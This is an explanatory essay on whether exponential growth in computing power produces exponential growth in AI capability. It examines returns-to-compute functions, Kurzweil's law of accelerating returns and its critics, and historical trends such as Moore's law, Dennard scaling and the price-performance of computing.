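# Does exponential growth in computing power bring exponential growth in capability?

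## The argument, its five premises and the mathematics behind them

Computing power, the capacity of machines to carry out arithmetic, has grown exponentially for more than a century. Many forecasters reason that the computing power people use keeps doubling at short intervals, and that what a machine can do depends on how much computing power it has. They conclude that capability and technological change must also grow exponentially, that each new generation of machines must outdo the last by a wider margin than the one before, and that a society that depends on these machines must change faster and faster.

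The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this reasoning its best-known form, the "law of accelerating returns", and similar claims still appear. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year, and extrapolate to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 (2023) by 2030. They base these figures on the difficulty of the tasks that models complete, which has doubled about every seven months, and name growing computing power as a key driver. They caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that exponential growth in computing power may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth "or anything in-between", depending on the function that links the two.

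### Terms

Compute, short for computing power, is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, or the capacity to perform them. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the compute used to build a model, and inference compute is the compute used for each answer or task afterwards. Price-performance is the amount of compute that a fixed sum of money buys. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. If a method needs half the operations, its compute counts double.

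Capability has no such unit. In the widest sense, it is what a machine can do, such as how well it plays chess or what share of exam questions it answers correctly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a stricter sense, the share of tasks that AI can perform at all, and distinguishes this from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks already within reach. The distinction matters for the argument because a company with four times the compute can run four times as many copies of the same model and get four times as much of the same work, without the model becoming able to do any new tasks.

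A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its current size. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). One is a bank account that earns 1% a year and so doubles in about 70 years. The other is Moore's law, which he states as the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. Exponential growth can therefore be slow or fast. If compute grows exponentially, the amount at time t is C(t) = C₀·e^(gt), where C₀ is the starting amount, g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by g.

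Returns to compute diminish when each additional unit adds less capability than the one before. Two different functions have this property. One is a power law in which capability is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent a, with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the capability. If a is 1, returns are proportional instead of diminishing. Economists describe such relations by their elasticity, the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in one input while the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the elasticity of a power law is constant and equal to its exponent.

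Under logarithmic returns, each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount of capability. The elasticity therefore shrinks as capability rises, because the same gain becomes a smaller percentage of the total. This can be hard to see on a chart. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a chart in which a model's accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line. The line represents logarithmic returns because the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A straight line indicates a power law only when both axes are logarithmic.

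### From growth in compute to growth in capability

Suppose that compute C grows as C₀·e^(gt) and that capability is a power law in compute, k·C^a, where k is a constant. Capability over time is then k·C₀^a·e^(agt), an exponential with growth rate a·g instead of g. Diminishing returns (a < 1) therefore slow the growth but keep it exponential. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how states might verify limits on AI, applies the same arithmetic to the pace of research. In that model, installed compute doubles every six months and the elasticity of research to compute is one half, so research capacity doubles every twelve months.

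If capability is instead logarithmic in compute, b·log C with b a constant, then exponential growth in compute adds a fixed amount of capability each year, and the graph against time is a straight line. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for research fields and other areas with many dissimilar problems, where people first solve the problems that need the fewest resources. It implies that exponentially growing resources produce output that grows linearly with time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the other direction in 1978, deducing a logarithm from the steady pace of first-rate scientific discoveries while resources grew exponentially.

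Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field follows the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and the square root of that total in young ones. The two curves can look much alike over a short range. But a square root is a power law with exponent 0.5, so when resources grow exponentially, output also grows exponentially under the square root, but only linearly under the logarithm. Other functions lie between the two. For example, if capability follows the square of the logarithm of compute, it eventually grows with the square of time, faster than any straight line and slower than any exponential.

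So diminishing returns alone do not refute the claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing capacity, then exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in capacity. This follows if intelligence grows as the logarithm of capacity, but not if it grows as the square root. Most of his evidence consists of measures that rose in a straight line while compute grew exponentially, and his conclusion holds for those.

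Other functions have a ceiling. Many measures of performance cannot exceed 100%, so their curves must flatten however much compute is added. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The score is close to 0% when capability is far below difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and close to 100% when capability is far above difficulty. The capability of new models can therefore keep rising after their scores have levelled off. In the middle of such a curve, from about 20% to 80%, scores often rise in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, as Ord notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*.

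The early part of an S-curve can also look exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data that other researchers had read as exponential growth in AI capability, and placed the inflection point in the past. They offer this as a sign that such forecasts are fragile and make no rigorous forecast of their own.

An error can have a floor in the same way. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses the standard formula for loss, a language model's error in predicting text: L = E + K·C^(−κ). Here C is compute, K is a constant, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and κ is the exponent that governs how fast the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. Lu's main point is that the exponent determines how much compute a given improvement needs, but how soon the improvement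 arrives also depends on how fast that compute becomes affordable.

### A worked example

If compute grows fourfold a year for five years, it grows 1,024-fold in total. The table shows capability over that period under four functions. The power laws start from 1. The logarithm starts from 0, and its unit is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The last column, which has a ceiling, describes a machine that fails half the time at first and whose error rate halves each year.

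| Year | Compute, and capability under proportional returns | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Power law, exponent 0.05 | Logarithm (units added) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.07 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.8 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 1.32 | 2.4 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 98.4% |

If compute doubles every six months, it grows 1,024-fold in five years. Over that time, capability grows 1,024-fold if the exponent is 1, 32-fold if it is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if it is 0.05. All three are exponential growth, but at 0.05 capability takes ten years to double, and its curve over five years is hard to tell from a straight line. A defender of the claim therefore has to show that capability follows a power law in compute, and also that the exponent is large enough, or compute grows fast enough,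 for capability to double within a period that matters.

### Ratios and differences

Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, in which a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3. Exponential growth is steady in the relative sense and accelerates in the absolute sense. If each year in the table brings one new generation of machines and the exponent is 0.5, every generation is twice as capable as the one before. The differences between successive generations are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the last exceeds the other four combined.

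Under the logarithm, the difference between successive generations stays at 0.6, so the ratio between them shrinks. On a scale that began at 10, the first new generation would be 6% better than its predecessor and the fifth about 5% better. Under the ceiling, the differences also shrink, from 25 percentage points in the first year to fewer than 2 in the fifth. With an exponent of 0.05, the differences grow from 0.07 to 0.09, but few real measurements could detect that increase.

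Whether the gains shrink, as they do in the last column, depends on what one counts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a similar curve, in which each 1% rise in the level of AI technology removes a fixed percentage of the tasks that only humans can do, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, an online post, instead proposes judging a model by its chance of completing many steps in a row. If a single mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the machine in the table has an even chance of completing one step at the start and 44 steps after five years. In the later years this number roughly doubles each time the error halves, so the machine's capability grows exponentially by this measure.

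### The five premises

The inference from compute to technological change holds only if all of the following are true.

1. Compute keeps growing exponentially. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Genewein and colleagues put the growth over the past decade at about fourfold a year and trace it to two factors: hardware that gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, and spending that grows 2.5-fold. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If it stopped growing and only the hardware factor remained, a power law with exponent 0.5 would double capability every three and a half years instead of every year.

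2. Capability has a scale on which "exponential" has meaning. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. If one defines capability as e raised to that score, the same data give a power law with an exponent of about 6.5. Thorstad presses the point with transistors, of which the best chips held 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who takes intelligence to be proportional to hardware must explain in what sense computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

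3. Returns to compute are at least a power law. Some of the strongest believers in rapid progress do not assume this. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, puts the intelligence of a model at roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.

4. Other inputs keep pace. A formula with compute as its only variable leaves out data, researchers and experiments, any of which may run short. Thorstad gives the arithmetic of a bottleneck: if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and one-tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths ninefold makes the whole five times faster, and everything after that can only double it again. A shortage of one input can in this way turn a power law into a curve with a ceiling.

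5. Technological change follows capability. Altman relies on a stronger version of this premise, since he holds that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If that were so, change could accelerate even under logarithmic returns, but he gives no measurements for it. Felten takes the opposite view in his second CITP post. Computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold, he writes, without making people ten billion times happier, because they do not value it for its own sake and must first find ways to turn it into things they do value. His example is medicine, where each doubling can help to find new drugs and to evaluate treatments, while health itself has improved at a pace closer to that of a savings account.

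## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics

Ray Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil (2001) applies the law to far more than computers, treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He holds that every evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He expects this to lead to the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. In statements that appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps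 both dates. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds the 2024 book overly idealistic and more attentive to possibilities than to difficulties.

In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, part of a bet on when a machine will pass for human in conversation, he expected 140 years of progress in the next thirty. Both figures follow if the rate reached at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade. For example, ten years at double speed, ten at four times and ten at eight times make 140. A rate that doubles smoothly gives about 100 years instead of 140, and about 15,000 instead of 20,000.

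That correction matters less than the lack of a unit for measuring progress. Kurzweil infers the doubling from the shrinking intervals between important events: billions of years for the first cells, tens of millions for the major changes of the Cambrian period, a century or two for a major innovation around the year 1000, and a few years for the World Wide Web.

### A chain of S-curves

The argument is more exact for computing. Progress in a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off as the method nears its physical limits. This slowdown gives engineers a reason to develop another method, which starts its own S-curve. The curves, joined end to end, form a continuing exponential.

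Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 bought with 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He reads the chart as showing that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputes these data. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

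A chain of S-curves is exponential, however, only if each technology multiplies performance by about the same factor in about the same time. If each adds the same amount, the chain is a straight line, and if each adds less than the last, the chain flattens into a larger S-curve. Kurzweil therefore has to explain why the factor would stay about the same, and he offers a short mathematical model to do so.

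### The model

In Kurzweil's model, V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

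To get the faster growth he sees in his chart, Kurzweil adds N, the money people spend on computing, and assumes it grows exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W. The growth rate of knowledge, which was constant, now grows exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth.

The solution printed in the 2001 essay, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), is proportional to a constant raised to the power t², so its growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. Kurzweil gives the correct solution, W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. There the growth rate does rise exponentially, so his conclusion follows from his assumptions.

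Kurzweil's model fits his data less well than the matching shape of the curves suggests. In both texts he describes the twentieth century with a fitted formula in which the growth rate of price-performance rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. In the model, that 1.2% must equal c₄, the growth rate of spending. But Kurzweil puts spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. If it had grown by only 1.2% a year, it would have been about $280 billion in 1900, when computing meant mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Spending must have grown much faster, so the model predicts far more acceleration than the chart shows. The model therefore does not explain the historical data, though the formula may describe them.

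The results also depend heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil considers this assumption cautious because innovation is "multiplicative, not additive" (Edge's *What's Your Law?*, 2004). If innovations multiplied one another, computing power would grow exponentially with knowledge, and the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the infinity also appears if computing power grows with the square of knowledge, as it does when both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil's appendix extends this to every exponent above 1, but he rejects those versions because matter and energy are finite.

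The table shows how knowledge grows under four assumptions, the first of which has diminishing returns.

| Computing power V in relation to knowledge W | Growth of W with constant spending | Growth of W with exponentially growing spending |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square root of W | With the square of time | Exponential |
| Proportional to W (Kurzweil) | Exponential | Double exponential |
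| Proportional to W² | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at an earlier date |
| Exponential in W | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at an earlier date |

Double exponential growth thus requires an exponent of exactly 1. It also requires each calculation to yield the same amount of new knowledge, however much is already known. Kurzweil assumes this without testing it. Even if the model were right, it would describe only how computers get cheaper and faster, since capability is not one of its variables.

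### From calculations to intelligence

Kurzweil connects computing power to intelligence by comparing computers with brains. He estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had scaled up from the computation needed to imitate the retina and arrived at about 10^13. The gap matters little to Kurzweil's forecast because, if computing power accelerates as he expects, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about nine years.

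Kurzweil extrapolates the fitted curve to predict that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. He calls these amounts "human brain capability" and "human race capability", but he also writes that hardware is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He thinks the most promising source for the software is the brain itself, which he expects engineers to copy using scanners of ever finer resolution. He also considers training neural networks (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) and having computers read the world's literature.

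Later in the essay, Kurzweil drops this qualification. He writes that human thinking is "stuck" at 10^26 calculations per second, while nonbiological intelligence grows double exponentially and will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful by the end of the century. This comparison makes sense only if intelligence is proportional to calculations per second, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

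He then uses a thought experiment to move from intelligence to technological change. A thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, would make a year "like a millennium". With factors of a million, an hour would bring a century of progress. Both results come from the faster thinking alone, since a million hours are about 114 years. The thought experiment assumes that the rest of research, such as growing cells, building instruments and running clinical trials, speeds up by the same factor. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, if a tenth of the work kept its old pace, a year could bring at most ten years of progress.

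### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against inferring progress in software from progress in hardware in the *Technology Review* article "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

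Their main argument was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", they write in an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). In further extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that breakthroughs come irregularly, and that nobody can write the software for a singularity without a deep understanding of cognition. In Kurzweil's model, the brake would make each calculation add less knowledge as knowledge grows. A strong enough brake turns exponential growth in resources into linear progress.

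In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* gives his more specific answer about the brain. He argues that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, an amount of complexity that engineers can handle. But a short description can be very hard to decipher, and the genome describes only a brain's starting point. Kurzweil himself estimated in 2001 that a brain's complexity increases more than ten-million-fold as a person interacts with the world.

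AI Impacts judges that Allen and Greaves offer too little evidence to settle the matter. Their case has since weakened on one point, because companies built the language models of the 2020s by training large neural networks on text, without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought essential. The companies also did not copy the brain from scans, as Kurzweil preferred, although he had mentioned the approach that worked. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience accurately, but it did not hold back software that could be improved by adding compute and data.

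### Modis on S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis raised a more general objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that natural growth follows the logistic curve, X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t−t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The early part looks exponential, but by the time the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it differs from a true exponential by 15%, and only about a sevenfold increase remains. Modis examines three cases that people had taken for exponential: American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. He places the point at which their growth began to look explosive at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase would remain after that point.

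Kurzweil had already accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves. Modis answers that these successive S-curves lie within a larger one, which also levels off. In a reply printed in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Kurzweil does not deny that there is a ceiling, but he estimates from the physics of computation that price-performance can still improve trillions of times before reaching it. They therefore disagree about how far away the ceiling is, which is hard to estimate from the early part of a curve. For example, when Modis fits an S-curve to world population since 1900, it levels off at or below ten billion people, but when he fits one to population since the time of Christ, it levels off at 1.75 trillion.

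Exponential growth must end, but an S-curve fitted too early can place the end much too soon, and some of his own forecasts have failed for this reason. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. His newest example, Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, had about 3 billion transistors, but the largest chip in Thorstad's comparison for 2022 had 114 billion, nearly 40 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at about a third of the population for the time being, but by 2022 two-thirds of the world's people were online.

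Modis is more persuasive on milestones. He lists 28 turning points, from the big bang to the internet, that get closer together as they approach the present. An exponential curve fitted to them puts the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. A logistic curve also fits them, but puts the next two in 2033 and 2078. In 2012 he saw no candidate for the 2009 milestone and took this as evidence for the logistic curve.

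He then raises a doubt that applies to both curves. People remember recent events better than remote ones, so any list of important events will cluster near the present, whether or not change has accelerated. An acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of it in a thousand years. People can also underrate recent events. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped to start the present AI boom, but few people at the time would have ranked it with the steam engine. A growth rate derived from a list of milestones therefore reflects the biases of the people who judged which events were important.

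### Technologies that did not accelerate

Modis also cites trends that slowed down or reversed, including deaths from car accidents and AIDS, nuclear power, and American economic growth. Kurzweil replies that none of these is an information technology. He writes that the law concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, which he measures in units such as calculations per second per dollar.

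This is narrower than Kurzweil's claim in his 2001 essay, which applies the law "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and treats economic growth, education and human lifespan as further examples. He wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. American life expectancy was about 77 years in 2000 and about 78 in 2023. He also predicted that the growth rate of the American economy would double every decade, which has not happened. Airliners, which a law of all technology should cover, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

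The physicist Jonathan Huebner goes further, arguing that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American reports this view and ridicules it. The two peaks are 43 years apart, which suggests that such counts are no more reliable than lists of milestones. Technologies that have improved slowly are better evidence, because speed and length of life can be measured in standard units.

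Kurzweil's narrower law, which covers only information technologies, is easier to defend but implies much less. Predicting faster change in medicine, transport or energy requires a further argument that cheaper computing removes whatever holds those fields back.

### How the predictions turned out

Several of Kurzweil's dated predictions bear directly on the link between compute and capability.

| Prediction | Date given | Outcome |
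|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 2000 | Correct: IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | About three years late: China's Tianhe-2 passed this level in 2013 |
| Computers read and model the content of documents | 2010s | Roughly correct: language models began to do this well around 2020 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of roughly 25 to 200 |
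| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Still open |

In the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, basing his forecast on how many moves ahead it would have to look. This is his clearest success. Chess suited the method because looking further ahead mainly requires more calculation, so he could estimate capability almost directly from computing speed.

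Kurzweil's clearest failure is his prediction about the price of computing. The 2005 appendix puts the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second, half the earlier estimate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for about $1,600 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is 200 times too few, or about 25 times too few if we count the simpler 8-bit operations that suit neural networks. The predicted acceleration did not happen either. Kurzweil's formula requires price-performance to have risen about 1,700-fold between 2016 and 2026, but the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report compounds to about 58-fold. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second between about 2031 and 2036, depending on which operations are counted.

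Machines nevertheless learned to read at about the time Kurzweil expected. Developers trained their models on thousands of expensive processors at once instead of waiting for a $1,000 computer with the capacity of a brain, and they also found better algorithms. Kurzweil had stressed the importance of algorithms in his reply to Modis, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Together they made the computer 43 million times faster at the same problem, which is a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

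## How fast computing power has grown

People use "computing power" to mean several quantities, including the number of transistors on a chip, the chip's speed and energy use, its price-performance, and the compute that developers put into the largest AI training runs. These have grown at different rates and changed pace at different times. Forecasters who expect compute to keep growing exponentially often cite Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors on a chip.

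| Quantity | Growth | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | Doubled every year until about 1975 | Every two years since |
| Clock speed of processors | Doubled about every two years from 1981 to 2000 | Nearly flat since the early 2000s |
| Computations per joule of energy (Koomey's law) | Doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 | Every 2.6 years since |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | Has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 | Comes in spurts |
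| Compute in the largest AI training runs | Grew 5.3-fold a year on average from 2010 to 2024 | About 4.2-fold a year after 2018 |

### Transistors, speed and energy

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five of the company's products and saw that the number of components per chip had doubled every year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) explains that he was interested in the number of components that made each one cheapest. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects ruin too many chips. Moore predicted that the number would rise from about 64 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. By 1975 Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half his forecast.

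Moore then attributed about half of the past growth to smaller components and larger chips, and the rest to cleverer use of the space between components. The new memory chip had almost no unused space left, so he now expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years. He was right for a long time. The transistor counts that Thorstad cites doubled 25 times between 1972 and 2022.

For about three decades, smaller transistors were faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion, the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same. If they reduce both by 30%, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, each switches about 1.4 times as fast, and each uses half the power. The chip can then do about 2.8 times as much work without getting hotter.

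Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Current leaks through transistors smaller than about 100 nanometres even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Faster switching would then have overheated the chips. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had risen from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, but then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Chip makers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

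Growth in energy efficiency slowed at about the same time. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for half a century, or about 83-fold per decade. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, or about 14-fold per decade. This slowdown matters to AI companies because the electricity supply limits how many chips they can run in one place.

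In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers the law finished after fifty years. Whether he is right depends on the version of the law. IEEE Spectrum reported that the cost of making each square centimetre of silicon had been rising by 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by 25% a year, so the cost of each transistor fell by about 17% a year. It warned that the cost per transistor might start to rise in 2015. Transistor counts kept growing after 2015, but a chip with more transistors is not necessarily faster, more efficient or cheaper for the work it does.

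### What kept the doublings going

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued in 2017 that exponential growth in computing power requires exponential improvement at three levels at once: the chip, the whole computer system, and the community of people who use it. If one level lags, it holds back the other two.

Chips can improve in this way because they consist of huge numbers of identical parts, and twice as many parts can carry out twice as many steps. Engineers can halve the area of a part by reducing its length and width by only 30% each. Cars have no comparable part that manufacturers could keep shrinking and multiplying, which helps explain why their fuel economy has never followed Moore's law.

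Adding processors speeds up a system only if the memory, cooling and links between chips keep up, and if the work can be divided among the processors. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, limits the speedup for a job of fixed size. If a tenth of the job must run in sequence, even a thousand processors finish it less than ten times faster than one. But people with more processors often take on larger jobs. Under Gustafson's law, if the sequential part stays the same size while the amount of data grows with the number of processors, the thousand processors do about 900 times as much work as one in the same time. Training a neural network is largely work of this second kind, because different processors can handle different batches of data. AI developers could therefore keep adding compute after individual processors had stopped getting much faster.

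The third level is the market. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so each new generation of chips needs many more buyers to pay for it. Denning and Lewis reason that adoption follows an S-curve, because users demonstrate the technology to others until few non-users are left. Like Kurzweil, they thought the industry could keep growing by moving to a new technology or market in time, and they expected many more years of exponential growth. Their account explains well why computing outpaced other technologies, but it doesn't show that the industry will keep meeting the conditions it gives for growth.

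The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors calculated that by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity in the field fell by about 7% a year. This finding counts against Kurzweil's second model, in which the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to spending. Under that model, an 18-fold increase in effort should have made chips improve far faster, yet the doubling time stayed at about two years. Growth was exponential because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

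### Tuomi's objection and the price of computing

Ilkka Tuomi, who disputes Kurzweil's data, doubts that the historical record shows a regular exponential at all. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) compares popular versions of the law with transistor counts for Intel's processors, which rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 family, and 54 months across the early Pentium models. Then the counts jumped because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip, which took one Celeron model from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as many authors claimed, a processor would have had about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000.

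Processing power is harder to measure. Intel's ratings in instructions per second rose about tenfold per decade, doubling roughly every three years, but stayed flat for about three and a half years after 1982. The ratings also don't measure how much each instruction accomplishes. Tuomi concludes that a computer's power depends on the task, and that nobody has a well-defined measure by which it has grown exponentially.

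Kurzweil replies to such objections that Moore's law covers only the last of his five technologies. He looks for exponential growth in price-performance over the whole century, where the irregularities of individual products matter less. Tuomi's own data partly support this answer. Between the first and last processors in his series, the number of transistors doubled every 24 or 25 months on average, close to what Moore predicted in 1975. An exponential describes growth over several decades well, but it would have predicted growth poorly over many periods of five or ten years.

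To measure price-performance, Tuomi collects economists' studies that adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Most of those available by the early 1990s found that prices had fallen by 20% to 30% a year. He converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23. He is still right that prices fell more slowly than popularly claimed, because halving every 18 months requires a fall of 37% a year.

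Later studies disagree about whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Ernst Berndt and his colleagues found that desktop computers became 18% cheaper a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% cheaper a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41% cheaper a year from 1994 to 1999, which resembles the acceleration Kurzweil describes. Ariel Pakes estimated that prices fell only about 17% a year in the late 1990s. The estimates differ largely because economists have no agreed method for valuing a faster processor or a larger memory.

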